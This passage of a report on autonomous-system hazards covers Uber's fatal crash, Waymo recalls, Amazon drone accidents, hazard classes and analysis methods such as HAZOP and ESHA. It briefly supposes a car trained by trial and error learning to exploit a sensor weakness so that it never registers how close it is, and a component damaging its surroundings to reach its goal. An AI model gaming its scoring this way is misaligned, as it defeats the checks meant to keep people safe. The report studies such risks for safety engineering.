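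The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing, which broke state law and may have been influenced by drugs. Putting the driver first is defensible, since her job was to watch the road. But the design also has a weakness, because it depends on someone staying attentive for hours at a time, and the NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect of supervising automation.

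Only one step in this sequence looks like a failure of generalisation. A person walking beside a bicycle at night, seen from the side, is an unusual combination of familiar things, and the classifier kept changing its label. This is an inference, because the NTSB describes the labels the classifier assigned but not the examples it was trained on. The other steps followed from design choices. Engineers had chosen to discard past positions, to leave out people crossing mid-block and to delay braking, and the software worked as designed. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

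Even if its classifier had kept changing how it labelled Herzberg, the system could have predicted her crossing if it had kept her past positions. Uber changed its software to do this after the crash and told the NTSB that the revised version would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash without anyone fixing the problem.

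### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi with no passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was injured. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall of this kind seldom involves taking cars to a garage. Waymo owns the whole fleet and changes the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive.

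According to the filing, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. A competent driver would stop or turn round, knowing that the surface of a flood gives little idea of how deep it is or whether the road is still there underneath. Some human drivers also enter floodwater, and some of them drown, so the fair comparison is with a competent driver.

The San Antonio car seems to have detected the flood, but it chose the wrong action. Gerstenecker's team saw the same combination in simulation, though the San Antonio car may have failed for a different reason. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that its engineers had considered floods and that the cars behaved differently on slower roads. Stopping on a fast road also risks a rear-end collision, so the error could lie in a written rule that weighed the two dangers badly, or in a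 learned planner with too few examples of flooded fast roads. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This made the car less likely to encounter a flood but did not change what it would do if it encountered one. NHTSA replied to the filing by asking for an amended report describing the final remedy.

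### Between the cones

Waymo's cars had more trouble with roadworks than with water. On 11 April 2026 one drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, recalled in The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". His description suggests that the planner had difficulty with several lanes merging at once, though a passenger cannot see what the software is computing.

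An experienced driver understands that a row of cones marks a lane closed because people are working there, even though the gaps are often wide enough for a car and the lane may look empty. If another hazard appeared in the open lane, a competent driver would normally brake rather than steer in among the workers.

In its filing for these events, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. One would expect a learned component to fail to recognise roadworks when it meets a new arrangement of cones, signs and machinery, whereas a wrong priority comes from how the planner weighs dangers against each other. Engineers may have set those weights by hand, or the planner may have learned them. The filing does not specify which Bay Area cars had which fault,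 and the field for the cause is again blank. Waymo is more specific about Phoenix, where it writes that the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

Waymo had stopped or limited freeway driving after each group of incidents. In June it updated the software to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow down when the car might be in them. It also expanded the role of remote assistance, in which a person advises the car without driving it. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

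Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo then made an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of its next recall filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, on 9 November, three cars drove past cones into lanes closed for construction. None of the eleven events caused a collision or injury.

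The recurrence is weak evidence about the cause. If one wrong setting had been responsible in May, correcting it would probably have ended the problem. Repeated failures after a correction fit better with roadworks varying so much that each update covers only some of them. But this is only an inference from the pattern. The November recall also includes cars with a newer version of the driving system, and Waymo describes the circumstances only as unusual.

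California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing on the state's freeways from 11 November, without waiting for the fault to be diagnosed. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the driverless cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the latest three entries were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that the restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The following week Waymo suspended freeway trips across the United States.

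### Four recalls and their numbers

Press reports give different numbers of recalled cars, mainly because they describe different recalls. On 19 November Waymo filed two more, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The often quoted figure of 3,871 is from the construction-zone recall in June, which covered only cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

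| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | Behaviour | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (spring) | 3,791 | Slows for a flooded lane on a faster road but may not stop | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones (June) | 3,871 | May enter roadworks and drive through at speed | Software update, finished by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | May enter a closed lane and keep driving in it | None yet, so no freeway trips |
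| Manual traffic control (November) | 4,488 | May not stay stopped after an officer's signal | Software update, finished on 6 November |

These counts cover all cars that ran the affected software, far fewer of which misbehaved. Rivers notes that Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Still, cars that share a program can make the same mistakes. Five cars entered the Phoenix roadworks on one day, and seven entered the Bay Area lanes on another. Five unrelated human drivers would be less likely to misread the same ramp closure in the same way.

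### A police car that swerves across the road

On 10 November, the day after the entries near Burlingame, a Waymo caught up with a traffic break on a Bay Area freeway, in which a police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic behind it so that crews ahead can remove debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

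In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, the motoring journalist Mack Hogan recalls encountering his first traffic break soon after moving to California. He did not know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, since an officer swerving with flashing lights presumably did not want to be overtaken. Hogan had no rule or previous example to follow, so he relied on contextual judgement, working out what the officers wanted from what he knew about police in general.

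Hogan thinks the Waymo would probably not have hit anything, because such cars are good at avoiding objects. The greater danger was ahead of the police car, where workers might have been standing in a road they thought was empty.

Of the cases described here, this one looks most like a failure to cope with a new situation, but it is also one of the least publicly documented. A video shows the manoeuvre but not what the system computed. The software may have failed to recognise the police car and treated it as a slow, erratic vehicle to get past. It may equally have recognised the police and tried to get out of their way, as a driver should when an ambulance comes up behind, which would be a sensible rule applied in the wrong setting. Waymo's descriptions of the two November recalls mention closed freeway lanes and junctions, but neither explicitly covers a moving roadblock.

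### An officer hidden from view

The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision at a junction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. The defect is that a car may stop when an officer signals but then fail to stay stopped.

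When a passing bus hides a traffic officer from view, a human driver assumes that the officer is still there and that the last instruction still applies. The driver waits for a new signal, or at least for a clear view of the junction. This requires only remembering the instruction and knowing that people still exist when they are hidden, not any special skill in reading gestures.

The Waymo case resembles Tempe in this respect, since Uber's system also lost information it had already collected. The published account does not establish why the Waymo failed to keep following the officer's instruction. The software may have discarded the instruction when the officer disappeared, which would be a design fault like Uber's. Or it may have kept the instruction and misread a later movement as permission to go, which would be a recognition failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)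 describes an earlier recall of cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off too soon, so there had already been problems with cars not staying stopped.

Either fault could have escaped many tests. The car would stop correctly in a test where the officer stayed visible, and an engineer would have to think of hiding the officer halfway through to find the problem.

### Delivery drones in Oregon and Arizona

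Accidents outside road traffic can be sorted in the same way. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell to the ground during test flights in light rain at Pendleton, Oregon. According to NTSB documents, false lidar readings led the software to register that the drones had landed while they were still high in the air, and it cut power to the propellers. A recent software update had made the lidar more sensitive to rain. This is close to an ordinary software error, because rain is foreseeable in Oregon and the mistake came from a specific change that engineers could identify and correct.

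On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones making deliveries in Tolleson, near Phoenix, hit the same construction crane within minutes of each other. Cranes are temporary and move, so a map of fixed obstacles may not include them. A helicopter pilot who saw a building site would look for a crane and keep well clear of it. A human dispatcher who knew of the first crash would have held back the second aircraft.

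The NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, opened investigations. After its own review, Amazon said there had been no problem with the drones or the technology supporting them. Two drones still flew into a crane, which points to a functional insufficiency even if no part broke and no program crashed. It is unclear from Amazon's statement whether the drones failed to detect the crane or detected it too late to avoid it. The company resumed deliveries after adding visual inspections of the area for moving obstacles such as cranes, which an onboard pilot would have looked for during the flight.

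## The kinds of hazard that result

Engineers usually look for hazards by asking what can break. In failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method, they list a machine's parts and functions, write down how each could fail, and work out what each failure would do to people nearby. For a delivery drone's obstacle detection, they would list a dead sensor and a crashed program, but they could easily miss a working detector that cannot recognise a crane.

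An analysis of this kind tends to miss seven classes of hazard. The classes overlap because they are places for an analyst to look, not separate causes. They include conditions that have not yet hurt anyone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, distinguishes hazards from losses in this way. Waymo's entries into closed lanes therefore count as hazards, even though they injured no one.

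| Class | What happens | Example | New or old? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with nothing broken | Every part works as built, and the machine does something dangerous | A car drives on into floodwater it has detected | Old, but much more frequent |
| Non-mission interaction | The machine harms something unrelated to its task | A robot mower runs over a hedgehog | Old, but more frequent without an operator or a fence |
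| Confident error | A component gives a wrong answer and no sign of doubt | A detector labels a child in a dinosaur costume as a statue | Old, but harder to catch |
| Lost safety task | Nobody does a job that the operator did unasked | No one on a driverless bus reacts to a smell of burning | Mostly new |
| Misplaced trust | A supervisor relies on the machine where it is weak, or ignores it where it is right | A driver stops watching the road | Old, but more frequent |
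| Breach of expectation | The machine does something that people nearby do not expect | A car brakes for a shadow and the van behind hits it | Old, but more frequent |
| Fleet-wide error | Many machines make the same mistake at once | Seven cars enter lanes closed for roadworks | Old, but on a larger scale |

### Harm with nothing broken

At the Hazards Forum's *AI workshop*, a meeting of British safety specialists, Rajiv Murali of the technology company Thales explained that an autonomous system can create a hazard just by doing what its makers intended. Training leaves some situations that the AI component handles badly, and the system eventually meets one of them. Older machines can also be hazardous when they work as intended, as when a revolving door traps a child's hand. But nobody can inspect a trained network for all the situations it handles badly, the way an engineer can inspect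 a door for gaps.

The main safety standard for car electronics did not cover such hazards. Under ISO 26262, first published in 2011, something that could injure people counted as a hazard only if it came from "malfunctioning behaviour of the item", meaning the vehicle system under analysis. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that this is too narrow. Their main example is a driver who thinks an automated steering function is smarter than it is and stops monitoring it. Manufacturers already had to guard against foreseeable misuse under the standard, but Salay and colleagues thought this was too simple. Long use of automation can also erode a driver's skill, so that the driver responds badly when needed, even though the car has not malfunctioned and the driver has not misused it. They recommended a definition that includes harm from complex interactions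 between people and vehicles.

Salay and colleagues' objection to the definition did not extend to wrong answers from learned components. For example, a car trained by trial and error, with penalties for driving too close to others, might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it never registers how close it is. They attribute this to a fault in the scoring, and they also count a bad training set as a fault. In their view, a learned component fails like any other software, by producing an incorrect output for some input, and the standard's existing failure analysis still applies.

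Defining a hazard by malfunction works only if somebody can say what the correct output would have been, and another part of the same work casts doubt on that. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component should do, but no one can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. A rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall would remove some false detections without defining a pedestrian. If a detector misses a woman pushing a bicycle, one engineer may call it a fault in the training set. Another may say that the detector met its required error rate and that this was one of the expected errors. Under a definition that depends on malfunction, whether there was a hazard depends on which engineer is right. The woman is in the same danger either way, which is a good reason to prefer the broader definition.

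Salay and colleagues also checked the standard's software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual components. About 40% of these, such as a ban on using one variable name for several purposes, made no sense for a learned component. The researchers advised against using a single network to drive the car, from camera image to steering command, because it has no stable parts for an assessor to examine.

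When the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 26262 in 2018, it kept the standard limited to hazards caused by malfunctions. It covered hazards that arise without a malfunction in a separate standard, ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022. ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, and also covers foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024 with guidance on AI in road vehicles.

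Manufacturers therefore have to use several standards together, and they can miss a hazard if the team that handles faults and the team that handles insufficiencies each leave it to the other. The driver with faded skills is still an awkward case, because an analyst can record the designers' assumption about the driver's skill as a gap in the specification only after noticing the assumption.

### Things outside the task

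Interactions outside a system's mission become hazardous when its training covers only the task. Engineers might train a robot mower on images of lawns, flower beds and garden furniture, and score it on how much grass it cuts. If hedgehogs neither appear in the images nor affect the score, nothing in training teaches the mower to avoid them. Salay and colleagues mention the related danger that a component trained by trial and error may damage its surroundings to reach its goal.

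A fault-based analysis starts from the mower's functions, none of which concerns hedgehogs. The mower's blades are also most dangerous to a hedgehog when they work perfectly. Ordinary mowers can injure animals too, but the person pushing one may see the animal and stop.

### Confident errors

Participants at the Hazards Forum workshop warned that algorithms trained on few samples "can be highly confident and very wrong". These errors cause harm when the rest of the system acts on them. If a detector labels a child as a statue with near certainty, nothing prompts the planner to allow for the child suddenly running into the road. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, advise analysts to check how a system handles inputs of differing certainty. A system that ignores these differences will have difficulty when a doubtful measurement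 contradicts a reliable one.

Fault-based analysis is good at finding failures that leave signs, such as a sensor that goes silent or reports an impossible temperature, and engineers add checks for them. A wrong label from a learned detector passes those checks because it has the same format as a right one. A fuel gauge stuck at half full is an old example of the same hazard. A second gauge would expose the fault, but a second copy of a learned detector would repeat the first one's mistake. Salay and colleagues suggest using detectors with different models and different training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This helps only if the detectors fail on different inputs, and two training sets collected separately may both lack examples of children in dinosaur costumes.

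### Tasks that nobody does any more

Designers automate the job they can describe, and a narrow system does only that job. A bus driver also notices smoke, a collapsed passenger or a wheel that sounds wrong. A fault-based analysis misses the loss of this work because it looks for failures in the system's parts and doesn't count the driver as one. The driver often appears in the analysis only as the person who will deal with a part's failure.

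ISO 26262 builds that assumption into its ratings. Analysts rate each dangerous event for severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause them) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm). Together, the ratings determine how rigorous the engineering must be, from level A to the strictest, level D. For example, suppose power steering fails at speed, and the failure has the highest severity and exposure ratings. The steering system is rated level B if at least 99 in 100 drivers could keep control, but level D if fewer than 90 could. Removing the driver can therefore raise the required level from B to D even if the steering system stays the same.

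*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* concludes that the autonomous system must supply every ability that older safety arguments assumed a driver had. A company that fits its own driving computer to another manufacturer's car should therefore ask that manufacturer which ratings relied on a driver. The problem remains when a person and a machine share control. Monkhouse, in a doctoral thesis on automated driving, reports that practitioners saw a need to re-examine controllability in such cases.

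This class of hazard is the closest to new, because most earlier automation left a person on board. Lifts have run without attendants for decades, but a lift moves only within its shaft, and a door sensor and an alarm button could replace most of what the attendant did.

### Supervisors who trust too much or too little

A supervisor learns little about a narrow system's limits from months of good performance. Those limits are also hard to guess, because the system may fail at things that people find easy. The U.S. Department of Transportation (U.S. DOT, 2024) defines highly automated transport systems partly by this difficulty, saying that they work in ways that may be beyond "the understanding, predictability, or possibly even intervention of highly trained operators".

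Larwood and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical tool that recommends where air traffic controllers should fit an unplanned arrival into the landing order. They based it on a December 2023 incident in which a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. If the tool's recommendations are hard to understand, the controller may begin to ignore them, including the good ones, or may follow them without understanding them. A fault-based analysis of the software would at most find that its output was unclear. It would not show which of these mistakes the controller will make.

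Overreliance on automation is a hazard that psychologists were already writing about in the 1990s. Better systems can make it worse, because supervisors lose vigilance and skill when they seldom have to intervene.

### Surprising other people

Drivers and pilots stay safe partly by predicting one another. Drivers expect a car on a clear road to keep moving, but a learned planner accounts for this expectation only if it learned to do so in training. A fault-based analysis compares the machine's behaviour with its specification, so it can miss a manoeuvre that meets the specification but surprises the driver behind. Even a stop that engineers chose as the safe response can cause this kind of surprise.

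An autonomous system may harm people far away from it. Koopman (2024), an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, describes a car that blocks a fire engine. The car hits nobody, but it may endanger people in a burning house several streets away. Koopman proposes that safety engineering should meet a set of safety constraints, which are limits that the people affected place on risk or other aspects of the system. One constraint could be "Do not obstruct emergency vehicles". An engineer could then treat a breach as a safety failure without first estimating how many people it would injure.

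Driverless cars, like learner drivers, can brake unexpectedly. In many countries, a plate on a learner's car warns other road users of this. Other drivers may recognise a driverless car just as easily but still not know what it is likely to do.

### One error in many machines

A human driver's mistake usually affects one car. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software, whose mistakes affect every car that runs it. The AI Incident Database lists an early case from 2022, when the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software on 80 vehicles after one crash.

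A fleet with the same average error rate as human drivers can still have many more cars fail at once. Suppose 20 human drivers pass a closed ramp in an evening, each with an independent 1% chance of misreading the signs and entering. The expected number of wrong entries is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, and the chance of five or more is about one in 700,000. If the 20 cars instead run software that misreads the same 1% of sign layouts in every car, the expected number is still 0.2, but all 20 cars enter at one closed ramp in a hundred.

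The hazard therefore does not show up in the average rate or in an analysis of one vehicle at a time. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 look for shared causes of failure, such as a single power supply feeding two brake computers, but within a vehicle rather than across the fleet. Manufacturers have long had to deal with faulty batches of parts, but weak brake hoses from the same batch burst at different times. A shared program can fail in every car that meets the same floods or road signs, and an update can introduce a new error or fix an old one across the fleet overnight.

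### Where other classifications differ

The word "hazard" means different things in different lists. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) uses it for root causes in development, and the first it lists is an inadequate description of the operational design domain. Such a description does not hurt anyone directly, but it makes it harder to test the system properly or to detect unfamiliar inputs, which can then lead to several of the seven classes. Anyone merging two lists should first check whether both contain causes or both contain dangerous states.

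Cummings is more concerned with where hazards come from and who is responsible for them, which she discusses in *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps* (*IEEE Access*, 2025). In a keynote that year, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she set out three areas: human behaviour in design and operation, AI blind spots, and the environment. Uber's decision to discard an object's past positions would fall under human behaviour in her scheme, because engineers made it, while the seven classes put it under harm with nothing broken. Her heading is more useful for assigning responsibility but less useful for finding the next such decision. Fleet-wide error also has no obvious place in any of her three areas.

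Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, divides self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into possible false detections (50%), unexpected actions by others (33%), missed detections (10%) and planning mistakes (7%). She writes that developers had anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes. It is hard to accept that they had not anticipated false detections, since she also writes that researchers have long known about them, and by 2018 Uber had delayed its car's emergency braking because it feared them.

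The cause of the 50% figure is uncertain too. The figure is the share of self-driving car crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Cummings compares it with about 30% for human drivers and infers that many of the self-driving cars had braked for something that was not there. But the share would also rise if self-driving cars were better at avoiding other kinds of crashes. Of 100 human crashes, about 30 would be of this type. If a self-driving car had the same 30 but avoided 40 of the other 70, the share would be 30 out of 60, or 50%, without any false detections.

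Cummings's second category emphasises what other people did. In its main example, a 2023 crash in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. But Cummings also reports that the Cruise car predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead and still sped up, so "unexpected" is a doubtful label. The dragging fits better under lost safety tasks, because a human driver who had just hit someone would probably have stopped and got out to look.

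Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned from the safety consultancy by the UK's nuclear regulator, lists six challenges in showing that an AI system is safe: behaviour that depends on data, differences in how developers build and maintain it, unexpected behaviour, people's tendency to credit it with thought and intelligence, interaction between people and AI, and trust by people and institutions. Half of the list concerns people, so it gives misplaced trust more weight than Cummings's crash categories do. None of the six is about people uninvolved in the task or about many machines failing together. These omissions may suit a nuclear site, which keeps the public out and is unlikely to run thousands of identical robots.

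Adelard recommends studying the whole system, including its operators, before studying the AI component. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, likewise warn that studying models or training data in isolation overlooks hazards that arise when components interact. Adelard suggests that operators may need to diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge and counteract some of the risk. But operators may also create hazards by misplacing their trust in the AI, so an analyst has to ask what will keep them alert and how they would recognise an error that comes with no warning.

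## Setting the limits of operation and searching for hazards

Before anyone can search for hazards, engineers have to write down what the machine will do and where. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, divide this description into three parts: the surroundings, the autonomous capabilities (what the machine can do without a person) and the operating scenarios (the sequences of actions and events it may go through). An analyst needs all three at once. If the front lidar on an airport shuttle fails, for example, the danger depends on whether the shuttle is crossing a junction, who else is there and whether it is raining.

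When a machine replaces an operator, the analyst also needs a list of everything the operator did. For example, a driverless taxi might approach a junction on a green light while a police officer, directing traffic because of a fire in a nearby building, holds up a palm to the taxi's lane and waves the cross traffic through its red light. Half a minute later, the taxi's light might turn red and the officer might wave the taxi's lane forward. A human driver would follow the officer's signals, stopping at the green light and going at the red one. Waymo's November recall over manual traffic control shows that driverless taxis do encounter such junctions.

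| Part of the scope | A plausible first draft | What the junction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | City streets with limits up to 40 mph, day and night, no snow | Junctions where a person directs traffic |
| Autonomous capabilities | Detects road users, reads traffic lights | Tells an officer from a pedestrian, reads gestures |
| Operating scenarios | Crosses on green, waits at red | The officer and the light disagree |
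| The driver's former tasks | Steers, brakes, obeys the lights | Obeys the officer, remembers the instruction, nods to show that it is clear |

### What a domain description leaves out

Engineers do not agree on what an operational design domain is. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions from work on automated vehicles. One covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, while another covers only the domain in which the vehicle can operate safely. Under the narrower definition, a company could respond to a crash at the officer's junction by concluding that the taxi had been outside its domain. It could say the same after any other crash, so no crash could disprove its claim that the taxi is safe inside the domain.

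The first draft in the table lists speed limits, hours and weather because they are easy to name. Each has a number or a standard word and usually appears on a map or in a forecast. A traffic officer has none of these, so nothing in the draft would lead an analyst to consider one. The draft may also name the wrong condition. Osborne and Hawkins use the example of rain. The danger may come from water on a camera lens or on the floor, and a spilled drink can wet the floor on a dry day.

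An engineer could also make the opposite mistake of specifying too much detail, such as each person's height, build, age, clothing and headgear, and each cupboard's colour and texture. Osborne and Hawkins warn that this produces requirements the machine does not need and training data that fit the list too closely. They prefer to start with a rough description and add detail only where a safety analysis or design decision shows that it matters.

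One team set limits of operation for a robot that carries small packages around a university building. Their first description covered little more than rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift and the working day, with stairs and toilets off limits. Their analysis showed that some furniture might be hard for the sensors to detect, so they added a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests under different lighting, no single sensor detected all three in every condition. The team could then state which sensors had to be working when the lights were off.

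This is a sensible way to control the amount of detail, though Osborne and Hawkins have shown it on only one application. Its weakness is that an analyst can refine only the categories already in the description. Their description divides moving objects into biological and mechanical ones. The officer is a biological object, and refining that category would add the officer's size and walking speed. But a description made of objects leaves out that the officer can give orders, so the taxi could keep a safe distance from the officer and still drive through on green.

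The list of the driver's tasks fills this gap if it covers more than the job itself. Engineers often compile such lists by hierarchical task analysis, splitting one overall task into smaller ones and recording their order. Dogramadzi and colleagues did this for a robot waiter, whose overall task was to deliver a drink. The smaller tasks included taking the order, fetching the drink and dealing with a customer who had left, but none concerned guide dogs. The same analysis for a taxi would produce pick-ups, routes and drop-offs. An analyst can find more tasks by going through the seven human roles described earlier and by riding with drivers. Watching drivers is likely to work better than asking them, since pilots told NASA's researchers that everyday adjustments were hardly worth reporting.

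### HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, and fault trees

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team combines each flow into or out of a system, such as a liquid, a force or a signal, with a set of guide-words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. "More" combined with pressure gives high pressure, and the team works out what could cause it and whom it could hurt. For the taxi, "late" combined with the braking command means the car stops in the middle of the junction.

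SHARD, developed at the University of York, adapts HAZOP for software. Its guide-words are omission, commission, early, late, coarse and subtle. A coarse error is a value that the receiving program can detect as impossible, and a subtle error is a permissible value that is wrong. A learned detector that labels a traffic officer as an ordinary pedestrian makes a subtle error.

Dogramadzi's team applied SHARD to the robot waiter in six sessions between April and June 2011. The sessions produced useful requirements, such as sensors on the arm to stop it driving into the bar. But the discussion kept moving from the robot's parts to its surroundings. A robot that crosses the room too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child, and the team could not judge the severity without knowing which. The guide-words did not help them list what might be in the room. The researchers warn that a set of guide-words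 can look so complete that a manufacturer assumes its hazard assessment is complete too.

What a team finds with HAZOP depends largely on what it applies the guide-words to. Osborne and Hawkins applied them to their description of the building as well as to the robot, and so learned that certain furniture mattered. HAZOP can therefore cover the surroundings, but only the parts that somebody has already written down.

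Failure mode and effects analysis starts from parts and functions, and works best once a detailed design exists. The Bristol researchers used it on a remotely steered rescue robot. One row of their table covers a camera that stops working, which they rated critical because the robot cannot recover without a repair. Another covers an operator who tries to send the robot somewhere its obstacle avoidance prevents it from going, so the method can include human mistakes. But it would miss a taxi that drives through on green at the officer's junction, because there is no failed part to enter in the table.

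A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. If several failures must all occur, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and, for small probabilities, adds them. As an illustration, suppose a robot waiter hits a child only if its camera misses the child and its bumper switch also fails. If the camera misses the child in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the switch fails in 1 of 10,000, the tree gives a collision probability of 1 in 10 million per encounter.

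The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 encounters the child is lying on the floor. The training images contained no such children, and the bumper is too high to touch one, so both protections fail together in half of these encounters. These cases alone give a probability of 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the tree's result. Dogramadzi and colleagues also point out that engineers can get hardware failure rates from reliability tests, but rates for software and human error are far harder to find. Even the hardware rates may not apply in a collapsed building.

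### Surveying the surroundings with ESHA

After the 2011 sessions, Dogramadzi's team developed Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), which begins with the robot's surroundings instead of its design. Its guide-words classify everything the robot might sense as either part of the background or an object. An object that moves with a purpose counts as an agent.

| Group | Guide-words | Examples at the junction (illustrative) |
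|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | The junction, wet asphalt, a kerb, smoke |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface and volumetric obstacles | A road flare, a fire hose, broken glass, a parked fire engine |
| Agents | Unintelligent automatic systems, autonomous systems and other robots, animals, humans | An automatic barrier, another driverless taxi, a police dog, the officer |

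The analyst further divides volumetric obstacles into those that are immovable, those that can be pushed aside, and those that move without a purpose, such as a rolling bin.

The team goes through the guide-words and lists what the machine might encounter under each. For every item, the team fills in one row of a worksheet with the object, how the machine should normally interact with it, the type and details of the failure, the consequence and the safety measures. In a 2011 worksheet for a rescue robot, one object was the edge of a vertical drop. The robot was supposed to avoid it, the failure type was "failure to interact", and the consequence was injury to people below. The suggested safety measures included sensors mounted high on the robot and hooks that would catch the edge as the robot fell.

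Safety measures can be inherent, such as a weak motor or soft materials. They can also be active safeguards, such as an automatic stop, or instructions to users. For the taxi, part of the worksheet might look like this (illustrative):

| Object | Normal interaction | Type of failure | Details | Consequence | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Taxi follows hand signals | Failure to interact | Taxi drives on at green | Taxi hits cross traffic or the officer | Put an officer's signals above the lights |
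| Officer | Taxi follows hand signals | Too much interaction | Taxi acts on a wave meant for another lane | Collision in the junction | Move only when the signal is clearly for the taxi's lane |
| Fire hose | Taxi stays off it | Failure to interact | Taxi drives over the hose | Firefighters lose water | Detect hoses, keep taxis away from fires |
| Smoke | Taxi slows down | Too little interaction | Taxi is still too fast to stop when the officer comes into view | Taxi hits the officer | Tie speed to visibility |

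The hose is the best argument for ESHA. An analyst who started from the taxi's functions, such as carrying passengers or obeying traffic lights, would probably not think of it. The guide-word "linear obstacles" at least prompts the team to look for long, thin things on the ground.

The worksheet is less useful for explaining why the taxi gets the interaction wrong. "Taxi drives on at green" could come from a detector that misses the officer or from a rule that ranks the light above the officer, and these need different remedies. The worksheet also treats each object separately, so the team may not consider what happens when a bus passes between the taxi and the officer.

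### How well ESHA has done in trials

People outside the team first tried ESHA at a workshop in Bristol in September 2011. Four of them spent less than two hours on the robot waiter and identified hazards such as a wet floor and a doorstep. They found many safety requirements, but they needed help from ESHA's developers and ignored the column for failure details. One session became chaotic because the instructions did not make clear that participants should finish each row before starting the next. Another exercise, on urban search and rescue, was difficult because nobody involved knew enough about rescue work to be confident about its hazards.

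In 2012 a master's student applied ESHA to a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. This was the most extensive trial at the time, and it produced long lists, from carpet edges and full-height mirrors to children playing with the robot. But the student compiled them by brainstorming rather than surveying a care home. Dogramadzi and colleagues accept that an expert might challenge some of the entries.

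Participants said that ESHA made them consider things they might otherwise have missed, but the trials did not measure whether it was better than another method at finding the hazards that later hurt people. According to Harper and Caleb-Solly, reports from later workshops were also mostly positive, but they were anecdotal and came mainly from academic researchers and students.

ESHA's developers argued in 2014 that its main categories were logically complete, since everything is either background or an object. But in 2021 Harper, who had worked on the original, wrote with Caleb-Solly that there was "no rigorous basis for asserting its completeness", because nobody had derived the guide-words from first principles. They began looking for a formal classification to replace the guide-words. A better classification would help, but analysts would still have to think of the specific cases within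 each category, such as a traffic officer under the existing guide-word "humans".

### Analysing control with STPA

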